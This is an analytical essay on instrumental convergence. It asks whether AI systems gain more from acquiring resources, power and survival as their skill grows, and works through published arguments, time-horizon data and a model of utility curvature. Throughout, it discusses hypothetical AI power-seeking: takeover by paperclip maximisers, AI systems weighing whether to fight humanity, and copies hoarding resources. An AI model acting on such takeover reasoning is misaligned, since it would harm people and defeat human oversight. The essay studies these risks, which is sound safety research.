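# Do the gains from power, resources and survival grow as AI systems become more capable?

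## What an instrumental margin is and why its size matters

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same means. An agent here is anything that has goals and picks the actions it expects to serve them, which includes people and perhaps companies and AI systems. Its final goals are the things it wants for themselves, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with the final ones. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own every Victorian stamp could both use more money, and both need to stay alive to keep working toward their goals.

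Most of the interest in the idea comes from worries about AI. Stephen Omohundro wrote two early papers on it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it the form that most people now discuss. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine might have no final goal except calculating more digits of pi. He argues that one could still predict that such a machine would have a use for computers and energy and a reason to stay switched on, and that humans might get in the way of both. He lists five such common means: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive improvement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats as a broader category that includes most of the others.

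### From useful to worth doing

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes two claims. The first is that attaining any of several things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. The second, which he presents as following from the first, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.

Most of the difficulty is in the step from the first half to the second. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) calls the first half Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and he adds a further, catastrophic grade of pursuit. He uses bank robbery to show that the first half can be true without the second. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other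 people's welfare.

The money gives him what philosophers call a *pro tanto reason* to rob the bank, one that counts in favour of the act but that other reasons can outweigh. It does not give him a *dominant reason*, one strong enough to outweigh everything against the act. Predicting behaviour requires dominant reasons, and the first half of Bostrom's thesis establishes only pro tanto ones.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow draws the same distinction with a less extreme example. He says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Neither philosopher denies that the money would be useful.

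### Gross and net margins

So the gap between the two halves is a matter of amount. The *instrumental margin* is how much better an agent expects to achieve its goals with some extra power, resources or survival than without them. The *gross margin* is this amount before subtracting the effort, risk and damage to the agent's other aims involved in getting the extra. The *net margin* is what remains after subtracting them. A positive gross margin is enough to give the agent a pro tanto reason to want the extra. Pursuing it is worthwhile only if the net margin is positive, and even then another plan may be better.

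Decision theory has a precedent for the gross figure. Bostrom notes that formal models measure the value of information as the expected value of the best decisions an agent could make with the information, minus the expected value of the best decisions it could make without it. This value is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it learns, and it is zero for information that will never change a decision. Spare resources behave in much the same way if the agent can leave them unused without loss. It is therefore easy to show that almost any agent has some use for more resources, but doing so establishes little about how much the agent would gain from them.

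If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the arithmetic is:

net margin = *p* × gross margin − (1 − *p*) × loss from failure − effort − damage to other aims

In this example with invented numbers, a woman is considering a robbery. The money is worth 40 to her, the effort of planning counts as −5, and prison would count as −200. The wrong done to other people counts as −300 whether or not she is caught. She has an even chance of escaping with the money, so her net margin is 20 − 100 − 5 − 300, or −385. If she were skilled enough to succeed every time without effort, the net margin would rise to −260, and she still would not commit the robbery. If she had no scruples but only her original skill, it would be −85. It is positive, at 40, only when she is both perfectly skilled and unscrupulous. The gross margin is the same in all four cases.

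Thorstad's robbery example assumes a perfect thief who faces no risk, so only the thief's other values decide whether he robs. In Gallow's case, the decision depends on effort and risk. This difference matters when agents become more capable, because getting better at acquiring things can directly reduce effort and risk but has no obvious effect on how much an agent minds the harm it does.

The numbers in the example have meaning only in relation to the robber's other preferences. An agent's choices show how it ranks gambles, and any scale that preserves that ranking will do, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both work for temperature. Tarsney rescales every agent's utilities to fit between 0 and 1, which loses nothing because his agents face finitely many possible outcomes. Multiplying all the robber's numbers by a thousand would not change her behavior, so a margin of 40 in one agent and 4,000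 in another does not show that the second wants the money more. Comparisons within one agent hold on any such scale, such as 40 for the money against 300 for the scruple, or the largest risk of prison the agent would accept for a given sum.

The claim that margins grow with capability therefore has to mean that they grow relative to the same agent's competing considerations. One can compare an agent with a more skilled version of itself, as long as both have the same goals and are measured on the same scale. But if the gain from extra resources doubles and the competing considerations double too, the agent's choice does not change.

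### With and without what?

A margin is a difference, so it needs a baseline, and people who take instrumental convergence seriously have warned about choosing the wrong one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an explanatory wiki on AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. Buying it is better than doing nothing, but it is a poor plan because somebody else sells a ticket for $400. Calling a strategy convergent therefore requires believing that no alternative would serve most goals better.

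Nathaniel Sharadin bases an objection on this in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it "promotes" one of its goals, and Bostrom never explains what promoting a goal means. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing fails as a baseline in odd cases. If a job applicant will get the post only by keeping quiet, then keeping quiet promotes the goal, but it doesn't make success more likely than doing nothing would, because here the two are the same. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed baselines and concludes that promotion is contrastive, meaning that an act promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative act.

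Sharadin thinks the alarming conclusion no longer follows once the alternative is specified. He gives the example of a man called Brett. Cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal Brett has better than cooking and eating poison, but that is no reason to avoid him unless those are his only two options. Likewise, acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with nearly any goal, but few agents will ever face that choice. The dangerous comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals extreme resources are no more helpful. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

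Sharadin gets the same result from a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like one where the goal is met. A dollar beyond his first million does not make the world any more like one in which he has his gum. For open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, he distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, since pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways. The gross margin from having resources can therefore be large even when the net margin from pursuing them is small or negative.

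The gum case may prove slightly less than Sharadin wants. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check the count and confirm that each paperclip meets the specification, then check again, with each round adding less than the one before. A million dollars could help the gum buyer in a similar way, say by paying for a taxi to another shop if the first is shut, so the chance of success probably does go up very slightly. But Bostrom's machine keeps checking only while it has nothing better to do and the checking uses up nothing that matters to it, and an agent with any other interests will usually have something better to do. The remaining disagreement between the two philosophers is mostly about size. Sharadin says in a footnote that reasons of this kind, if they exist, are likely to be extremely weak.

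### The reply from capability

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes the sceptical point with one of her own goals, some good romance. She thinks taking over the universe would help with this if it took no effort or resources. Because it does take them, she finds the idea laughable for this and almost any other human goal. She treats whether takeover is a sensible step towards a given goal as a quantitative, empirical question, and her answer for human goals is nearly always "not remotely".

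Grace also states the obvious reply that her position differs from that of a very capable AI system, which might find takeover far easier than any human would and might be better placed to survive the collapse of human civilisation. She agrees that takeover would probably be easier for such a system, but asks *how much* easier, and whether that is enough to move the plan from laughable to obviously best.

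Gallow disputes even the first step of the reply. He argues that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming that a superintelligence has low costs means assuming something about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown. This seems right about damage to the agent's other aims but only partly right about other costs. How bad failure would be depends on what the agent wants, but the likelihood of failure and the time and material an attempt uses depend on what the agent can do. The perfect thief has lower costs than the clumsy one whatever else she cares about, though in her case they did not fall far enough to matter.

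The reply is strongest when the potential gain is very large. Tarsney considers *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the gross margin on such power is nearly the whole distance between its present prospects and the best outcome it can conceive of. Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents, except those whose prospects are already very good without it and those that would lose a lot by seeking it. He also accepts that in a world of many strong rivals, where none can hope for anything like absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what an AI agent would do.

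### Four things that "capable" can mean

The reply combines several abilities that need not increase together. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, which is reasonable for his purposes but too broad for asking how a margin changes. It is useful to distinguish at least four things.

*Skill in acquisition* is an agent's ability to gain resources or power quickly, safely and with few resources. Grace's "how much easier?" is about this part of capability, which affects the net margin but not the gross margin. Bostrom's extreme case is a self-copying space probe. An agent that can build one can gain most of the uninhabited universe within reach with a single launch, so he concludes that expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of fairly marginal value. He adds that agents without such technology may often find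 it not worth investing anything in getting more resources.

An agent can become much more capable without gaining strength relative to its rivals, if they improve as fast. In one of Bostrom's examples, a latecomer may find that competitors already hold all the accessible resources. A machine somewhat cleverer than any individual could still be weak compared with a society. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them.

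An agent's *horizon* can mean how long it can work on a goal or how far ahead it cares about the result. The two can differ, since a system able to work unaided for a month may not care about anything that happens after the task ends. Short horizons reduce the margin on slow investments. In Grace's example, a player who mostly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her should not spend the time gathering resources for better chess-playing. Bostrom argues, however, that an agent which discounts the future need not ever stop expanding. A probe it might send a hundred million years from now is worth almost nothing to it today, but the resources needed to send the probe are discounted by the same factor, so the balance between them does not change. His argument works because the benefit comes soon after the resources are spent. When an agent must spend resources now and benefits only much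 later, discounting does reduce the net margin.

That leaves *skill in use*, how much an agent achieves with a given amount of resources. Even the direction of its effect is open to dispute. An agent that doubles its skill in use can do twice as much with the next computer it acquires, but also with the computers it already has, so it may have less need of another. Whether its margin grows or shrinks depends on how fast further achievement loses value for it.

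## Informal arguments that skill raises or lowers the value of resources

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could have reason to gather extensive resources even if it had no rivals, because better technology makes resources more useful and easier to acquire. Most people gather wealth well beyond what they need for food and shelter, and he attributes much of the excess to the pursuit of status, friends, mates and influence. A machine without rivals would have no use for status, but Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that it would want only enough computing power to run its own mind, perhaps with a virtual world. A separate argument, common in discussions of present-day AI systems, is that longer projects leave more time to benefit from early investments.

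### More from the same matter

The value of a resource to an agent depends on what the agent's technology lets it do with the resource. In 1900 uranium was useful mainly for colouring glass and pottery glazes, but by 1960 it was fuelling power stations. Bostrom expects technological progress to end with a technology that can turn space, time, matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal. An agent with this technology could turn an asteroid into living things, computers to run its own mind faster and for longer, or backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

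Part of this argument is that as technology improves, more goals give a reason to want the same resources. The iron in an asteroid was no use to a medieval king, whatever he wanted, but it would be some use to nearly any agent that could mine it and build with it. This supports the convergence in instrumental convergence, but it doesn't establish how much any one agent would gain.

The rest is about yield, where the gain is easier to calculate. Suppose an agent's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it has ten computers that each produce a million digits a day. An eleventh computer would add a million digits a day. If the agent then finds an algorithm that is twice as fast, the eleventh would add two million, so the gross gain from adding it doubles.

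But suppose the agent has to stop its ten computers for a day to get the eleventh. It used to lose ten million digits by doing this, and now it loses twenty million. The gain and the loss have both doubled, so the trade is exactly as worthwhile as before. If the agent would lose its existing computers in a failed attempt, that loss doubles too.

Better technology changes this agent's decision only if some competing consideration does not grow with it. Suppose an agent values computing digits of pi but also mildly dislikes theft. An algorithm that is twice as fast doubles what a stolen computer is worth to the agent but does not affect the dislike, so at some speed the agent will start stealing. This seems to me the most worrying form of the argument, because the agent's dislike of theft could look adequate in every test at today's level of skill and fail later without having weakened. The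 argument assumes that the agent values the billionth digit as much as the first.

### A lower price for the next unit

Bostrom uses the self-copying space probe to illustrate the argument that skill reduces the effort needed to acquire resources, which applies even to agents with little use for more. He extends the argument to a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use matter from other stars to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would help much less than the one before, but would also take less effort to acquire, so Bostrom thinks the expansion might continue indefinitely.

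Impatience looks like an obstacle to this. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within an agent's reach can grow only about as fast as some fixed power of time, whereas exponential discounting reduces the value of later resources much faster than that. One might expect a date after which further expansion is not worth the trouble. No such date arrives, because discounting reduces the costs as well. If a probe launched at time *T* costs *c* and brings in resources worth *b* after a delay of *L* years, then at a discount rate *r* its value today is:

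e^(−*rT*) × (*b* × e^(−*rL*) − *c*)

A distant launch date makes the first factor tiny, but it can't turn a positive number into a negative one.

Bostrom covers the delay *L* in a footnote with a remark about "a constant factor", which could be large for an impatient agent. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a probe that takes a century to return anything has to return about 150 times the resources spent on it. A self-copying probe might well return that much, but an ordinary investment would not. Bostrom accepts in another footnote that a very high discount rate could stop an agent from developing a technology at all.

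The argument is strongest for unclaimed resources, and Bostrom assumes that the part of the universe in question is uninhabited. But most of what an AI system could use in the near future is on Earth and belongs to somebody. Engineering skill reliably lowers the cost of mining an asteroid, but it is less reliable at lowering the cost of robbing a bank, because banks can buy better technology too.

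When resources are easy to acquire, such an agent can expand a great deal for a very weak reason, and a slightly stronger reason against expanding can prevent all of it. For example, if extra computers are worth a thousandth of a unit to the agent and it gives up nothing to get them, they are worth taking, but an objection worth two thousandths is enough to stop it.

### Time for early investments to pay off

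Gathering resources takes time, so it is more likely to help with long projects than short ones. Someone with a week to repaint a kitchen could use more money, but a business started to raise it would earn nothing before the week was over. Someone who wants to restore a forest over thirty years might do well to spend the first five getting rich and then buy the land. Similarly, an AI system with an afternoon to fix a bug would not gain by breaking into other people's computers. One with two years to design a vaccine might gain by spending its first few days doing so, if the extra computing power later saved it months.

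On this view, AI systems have had little reason to gather general-purpose resources because their tasks have been short, and they will have more reason as the tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can be used to estimate how fast the tasks are getting longer. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

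GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, and the long-run trend was then a doubling every six or seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027, rather than in 2030 as the original trend implied.

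The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. A January note on the measure's limitations by one of its creators (METR, 2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. For work inside AI companies, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons extrapolated from METR's results at an 80% success rate are 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times longer than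 Google's.

A time horizon, even a perfectly accurate one, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, but the investment argument depends on how long the agent takes. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent that does a week of human work in a day has only a day in which an investment can pay off. This matters a lot for a business that has to wait for customers, but little for investments that also run at machine speed, such as getting more processors.

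A longer task also does not always offer more opportunity for investment. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split up and done separately. Yet a faster computer bought at the start of such a job would pay for itself many times over. A single difficult bug that takes 27 hours to find may offer no such opportunity. The value of an investment depends on how much work the new resource will contribute to, and the tasks in the suite were not chosen to measure that. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. The January note calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught", partly for this reason.

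An agent's time horizon affects whether it could carry out an investment plan. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that a plan achieves nothing if the agent later drops it, and compares this to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour can't benefit from an investment that takes a month to pay off, but one that can keep a difficult project going that long perhaps could.

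### How far ahead the system cares

The AI system would also need a goal that the power would help it achieve, which Carlsmith treats as a separate requirement. A system that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing by taking over the world if doing so takes longer than that, however good it is at long projects. Its goal has to allow enough time both to gain the power and to use it.

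The usual reason for expecting AI systems to care about distant results is that developers will train them to do long tasks. Carlsmith finds this argument hazier than the others he examines. Training a system to make money over the next year gives some reason to expect it to care about results a year away, but much less reason to expect it to care about the whole future of the reachable universe, which many of the classic arguments assume. METR's trend is therefore at most indirect evidence that systems will care about distant results. Developers will presumably give longer tasks to systems that can complete them, and training on those tasks may lengthen the period the systems care about, but nobody has measured that effect the way METR measures the length of tasks systems can complete.

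The investment argument can also apply to a system whose own tasks are short. If each copy of a system runs for a week and then stops, but all the copies have the same goals and care about results years away, a copy might have reason to gather resources that only later copies would use.

### When a skilled agent needs less

None of the three arguments rules out that an agent might finish its task and have no use for more resources. For example, a system whose only goal is to index a library of a million pages, and which indexes a thousand pages per hour of computer time, needs 1,000 hours. If it has only 200, each extra hour lets it index another thousand pages. If it becomes skilled enough to index ten thousand pages per hour, it needs only 100 hours and would gain nothing from adding to the 200 it has.

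The result is different if the system starts with only 50 hours. After the tenfold improvement, it still has fewer than the 100 hours it needs, and each extra hour now lets it index ten thousand pages instead of one thousand. For a satiable goal, then, greater skill can raise the value of extra resources while the goal remains out of reach, but that value drops sharply once the agent can reach the goal with what it has. Observations made only before that point would match what the argument from better technology predicts.

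The sceptic's claim is therefore stronger for small goals than for large ones. An agent that wants to index one library will probably pass the turning point early. One that wants to cure every disease might never reach it, although its goal is just as satiable in principle.

Skill can also reduce the amount an agent keeps in reserve. Much of the reason to hold general-purpose resources such as money is that the future is uncertain and they are useful in many different futures. A shopkeeper who can't predict sales needs to keep extra stock. Standard formulas for stock control make this reserve proportional to the typical size of the forecasting error, so a shopkeeper who halves the error can halve the reserve. An agent that can predict exactly what its plan will require has little reason to collect anything else.

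Bostrom gives a biological example of this, though he uses it to make a point about intelligence. The larva of the sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. It has less information to process once it has settled, so that part of the brain is worth more to it as food.

But the sea squirt lives in an unusually stable environment. Better forecasting helps with weather, machinery and anything else that doesn't react to the forecast, but it helps less with rivals who are also getting better at forecasting and try to be unpredictable. A more skilled agent may also choose riskier and more complicated plans because it can handle them, just as a better climber attempts harder mountains and doesn't necessarily carry less rope. The prediction of a smaller reserve is therefore good for an agent that keeps the same plan in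 a stable setting, but weak for one competing with others of similar ability.

### Removing the last doubt

The standard reply to the point about satiable goals is Bostrom's example of an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and never stops checking that it has made them. Carlsmith discusses a later version, from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which the agent has to make at least one paperclip. It makes one, then takes over the world to check the paperclip again and make some spares.

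The logic is sound if the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure it has made its paperclip. Certainty would then be worth one millionth of a paperclip to it, so it should take the resources for another check if doing so has no downside.

Carlsmith asks what would happen if the takeover attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the agent shut down and its one paperclip destroyed. With the figures above, the expected loss from that risk is ten thousand times the value of certainty. The takeover would be justified only if its chance of failing were below about one in a million. Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows how close to "free" Bostrom imagines a takeover to be.

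Greater skill doesn't clearly strengthen the agent's case for a takeover, because it makes the agent less likely both to fail at the takeover and to be wrong about whether it has made a paperclip. If its doubt about the paperclip falls to one in a billion, a takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in a billion. The doubt would probably disappear first, because checking a paperclip is easy and nobody is trying to prevent it, whereas a takeover has opponents. Some doubts might survive any amount of skill, such as the possibility that the agent is living in a simulation and the wire never existed. But they give the agent a reason to collect resources only if the resources would help to settle them.

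Even when a takeover carries no risk of failure, a second interest is often enough to make it not worthwhile. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the coming week with their family and also to make one paperclip. If a takeover would mean a month away from home, the obvious choice is to stay, make the paperclip and be very slightly less sure of having made it. Carlsmith accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent could take over the world without losing any time with its family, but notes that this reply requires assuming more and more power. He thinks the situation would be extremely scary if AI systems really could take over with great ease and by many different routes, but he objects to reasoning about weaker systems as though they were in that position.

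The reply is stronger if the goal has to stay achieved. An agent that only has to make one paperclip is nearly finished once the paperclip exists, but an agent that has to make sure the paperclip still exists in a million years must also protect it from fires, thieves and wars. More resources would help it guard against many of these. The remaining risk is now more than one in a million, and reducing it might be worth a real chance of failure. Bostrom's agent, with its one home planet to protect, is in this situation. A modest goal is therefore less reassuring if it has to stay achieved for a long time.

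### Uncertain fights and the offer of a share

Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) considers AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. A lower chance of winning makes such a system less dangerous if it fights, and also less inclined to fight, because cooperation compares better with the gamble. The danger therefore falls proportionally more than the chance of winning. This is also an argument that the gains from power grow with capability, because an AI system that becomes more likely to win also has a stronger motive to fight.

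How much stronger depends on what it would get by cooperating. Suppose people offer a system 1% of all available resources, and the system values total victory at 1 and defeat at 0. If its goal is easy to satisfy, the offer might be worth 0.95 to it, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 95%. If it values every unit of resources equally, the offer is worth 0.01, so fighting is the better choice even with a 2% chance of winning.

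If both systems become more skilled at using resources, the easily satisfied one can do more with its 1%, so the value of its peaceful result may rise from 0.95 to 0.99, and it will need to be surer of victory before it fights. The other can also do more with its 1%, but it could do more with everything else by the same proportion, so it would still fight at any chance above 1%. Both may also become more likely to win, which could outweigh the change in the first system's threshold. A commenter on Carlsmith's post makes a related point about compromise in general, that the gains from taking over can shrink relative to those from compromise even as a takeover becomes easier.

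Shulman uses the same comparison to make practical suggestions. If developers can't make AI systems reliably safe, they might at least give them demands that take few resources to satisfy, and make credible promises that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* defends a similar policy. The policy would reduce what an AI system stands to gain by disempowering its developers. It would also give the system a reason to behave safely, because the developers would withhold the reward if they caught it doing something dangerous. Greater skill makes the policy easier to carry out, because a more skilled system with a satiable goal needs a smaller reward.

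The policy is useless against a system that always wants more. In an abstract for a 2011 conference, Shulman argues that such systems are rare, and that very different goals lead to risk aversion about resources, with only "a narrow class of exceptions". A risk-averse agent would rather have half of something for certain than an even chance of all of it or nothing. The pi calculator values every digit equally, so it is indifferent between the two and is one of the exceptions. Whether the exceptions are rare in practice depends on which goals AI systems end up with, and we can't determine that by counting possible goals.

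## An economic model of skill, resources and goals

Greater skill makes an extra computer worth more to the pi calculator but can make it worthless to the library indexer. Most goals probably lie in between, where the effect of greater skill is less obvious. Economists have a standard measure of how quickly people lose interest in having more of something, and in a simple model this measure determines whether skill in use raises or lowers the gross margin. The model below takes this textbook economics, which was developed mostly to study money, insurance and working hours, and applies it to agents in general.

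### The curvature condition

Suppose an agent's achievement *y* depends on its skill in use *A* and its resources *r* as follows:

*y* = *A* *f*(*r*)

The function *f* gives what resources produce at a fixed level of skill. It can include diminishing returns, so that the tenth computer adds less than the first. The agent values its achievement *y* at *u*(*y*), which rises with *y* but may rise more slowly as *y* gets larger.

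A small addition to the agent's resources raises achievement at the rate *A* *f*′(*r*), where the dash marks a slope, and the agent values each further unit of achievement at *u*′(*y*). The marginal value of resources is therefore *A* *f*′(*r*) *u*′(*y*). Skill affects this in two ways. It makes the extra resources more productive, but it also raises *y*, which lowers *u*′(*y*) if further achievement is losing value. Differentiating with respect to *A* gives both effects:

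*f*′(*r*) *u*′(*y*) + *A* *f*(*r*) *f*′(*r*) *u*″(*y*)

Because *A* *f*(*r*) is just *y*, this simplifies to:

*f*′(*r*) *u*′(*y*) (1 − *k*), where *k* = −*y* *u*″(*y*) / *u*′(*y*)

The number *k* is the agent's *relative curvature*. If *k* is 2, a 1% rise in achievement makes the next unit of achievement worth 2% less. Economists call *k* relative risk aversion, because an agent that values each further gain less than the last will turn down a fair gamble. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013, reprinted from 1964) sets out a measure of risk aversion for money. It also considers risks as a proportion of a person's total assets, which is the sense of "relative" here.

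Since *f*′ and *u*′ are both positive, the direction of the effect depends only on *k*. Greater skill raises the marginal value of resources where *k* is below 1 and lowers it where *k* is above 1, and the two effects cancel where *k* equals 1. For a larger addition to resources, the gross margin grows with skill if *k* stays below 1 between what the agent would achieve without the addition and what it would achieve with it. If *k* crosses 1 within that range, the result depends on the whole range.

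The condition depends on how the agent values achievement, not on how quickly the returns to resources diminish. If the thousandth computer adds little, that can make the margin small at every level of skill, but it doesn't make the margin shrink as skill rises. Diminishing returns are therefore no reason to expect a cleverer machine to lose interest in more computers.

Labour economists use the same formula to work out whether people work more when their pay rises. Macmillan's textbook page *The Effect of a Higher Wage Rate* gives the example of Clive, a worker whose wage rises from $10 to $20 an hour. Each hour now earns him more, which is a reason to work longer (the substitution effect). He is also richer for the hours he already works, which is a reason to take more time off (the income effect). Either effect can be stronger. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply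 Elasticities*, calculates which one is. A 1% rise in the wage makes an hour of work earn 1% more, but it also raises the worker's consumption by 1%, which lowers the value of further consumption by *k*%. The benefit of working another hour therefore changes by (1 − *k*)%, so a worker with no other income works longer only if *k* is below 1. The wage corresponds to skill in our model, and hours correspond to resources. Chetty's average estimate of *k* for people is about 1, the value at which a higher wage would leave hours unchanged.

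### Doubling an agent's resources

To illustrate the condition with numbers, take the simplest case, *f*(*r*) = *r*, and suppose an agent can double its resources from 1 to 2. The gross margin is then *u*(2*A*) − *u*(*A*), which the table shows for five ways of valuing achievement.

| Value of achievement, *u*(*y*) | Relative curvature *k* | *A* = 0.1 | *A* = 0.5 | *A* = 1 | *A* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
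| *y* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| √*y* | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| ln *y* | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/*y* | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 − e^(−*y*) | equal to *y* | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.047 |

Each row is a different agent with its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The pi calculator belongs in the top row, where the margin is *A*. The agent with logarithmic values cares about proportional changes in achievement. Doubling its resources doubles its achievement at any level of skill, and it always values a doubling at 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Becoming a million times more skilled would therefore not change how much it wants the extra resources.

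The bottom row shows a satiable goal with a soft ceiling. Complete success is worth 1, which the agent approaches but never reaches. The goal's relative curvature equals the agent's achievement, so the agent starts out close to the pi calculator, but further achievement adds less and less value. The gross margin rises to a peak of 0.25 at a skill of about 0.69 and then falls towards zero.

Now suppose that the process of acquiring the second unit of resources subtracts a fixed 0.1 from the agent's utility. Utilities only rank gambles, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper about training AI systems to avoid gambles over resources, warns against reading them as measures of motivation. An agent that gains less utility from its thousandth dollar than from its tenth won't necessarily work less hard for the thousandth, unless it also minds effort. On the scale of the bottom row, the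 subtraction means that the agent minds acquiring the resources as much as it would mind a ten-percentage-point drop in its chance of getting everything instead of nothing.

At a skill of 0.1, the gross margin of 0.086 is smaller than the cost, so the agent has a pro tanto reason to acquire the resources but doesn't acquire them. At 0.5 and at 1, the margin is more than twice the cost, and the reason is dominant if nothing else counts against the acquisition. At 3, the margin is only 0.047, which is again smaller than the cost. The agent therefore acquires the resources only when its skill is between about 0.12 and about 2.18.

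The reply from capability and the sceptic's answer can therefore both be right about one agent with one unchanging goal, at different levels of skill. The agent wants the resources over a wide range of skill, with an upper end about 18 times the lower, but a small increase is enough to enter that range. Raising the agent's skill from 0.1 to 0.2 takes the margin from 0.086 to 0.148, so somebody who tested the agent at 0.1 and found no interest in extra resources would be wrong about it at 0.2. If the cost were above 0.25, no level of skill in use would make the acquisition worthwhile.

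At the same cost, the pi calculator acquires the resources once its skill reaches 0.1 and at every higher level. The logarithmic agent acquires them at every skill level. For the agent with *k* = 2, the margin is 1/(2*A*), so it acquires them only until its skill reaches 5.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the cost is fixed. Skill in acquisition could lower the cost while skill in use changes the margin. If *A* measured both skills and the satiable agent's cost were 0.1/*A*, it would want the resources at skills between about 0.44 and 3.5. It would start wanting them at a higher skill than under a fixed cost, because acquisition costs more at low skill, and it would also stop at a higher skill. It would still stop eventually, because the margin on this kind of goal shrinks faster than the cost. Tarsney concludes from a more general model of power-seeking that predictions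 need well-motivated assumptions about its costs and risks as well as about the agent's goals. This example shows why, since moving from one plausible cost to another changes whether the agent wants the resources at a skill of 3.

### When skill replaces resources, or depends on them

Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more useful, and substitutes when one can stand in for the other. A programmer's skill and her computer are complements, because a better algorithm gets more out of every processor. For a traveller in Brazil, knowing Portuguese and having an interpreter are substitutes, because learning the language lets her do without the interpreter. Multiplying skill by resources is therefore a natural assumption for the programmer but a poor one for the traveller.

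The extreme case of substitution is *y* = *A* + *r*, where a unit of skill has the same effect as a unit of resources. The marginal value of resources is then *u*′(*A* + *r*). Skill no longer makes resources more productive, so it affects their marginal value only by bringing the agent closer to its goal. As skill rises, the marginal value of resources stays the same for the pi calculator and falls for every agent with diminishing value.

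At the other extreme, the scarcer input limits the result, so *y* = min(*A*, *r*). An agent that can only manage one factory gains nothing from owning a second. As its skill rises from 1 to 2, the second factory becomes fully useful. Beyond 2, more skill adds nothing unless the agent gets more factories.

The following table gives the satiable agent's gross margin on doubling its resources from 1 to 2. The agent's goal is the same in every row.

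| How skill and resources combine | *A* = 0.1 | *A* = 0.5 | *A* = 1 | *A* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = *A* × *r* | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.047 |
| *y* = *A* + *r* | 0.210 | 0.141 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| *y* = min(*A*, *r*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |

With the same cost of 0.1, the agent whose skill replaces resources wants more of them while its skill is low, but permanently stops wanting them at a skill of about 0.84. The agent with the factories wants nothing extra until its skill reaches about 1.32, and wants the second factory at every skill level above that. At a skill of 3 it is as satiable as the other two agents, but it can get closer to its goal only with more resources.

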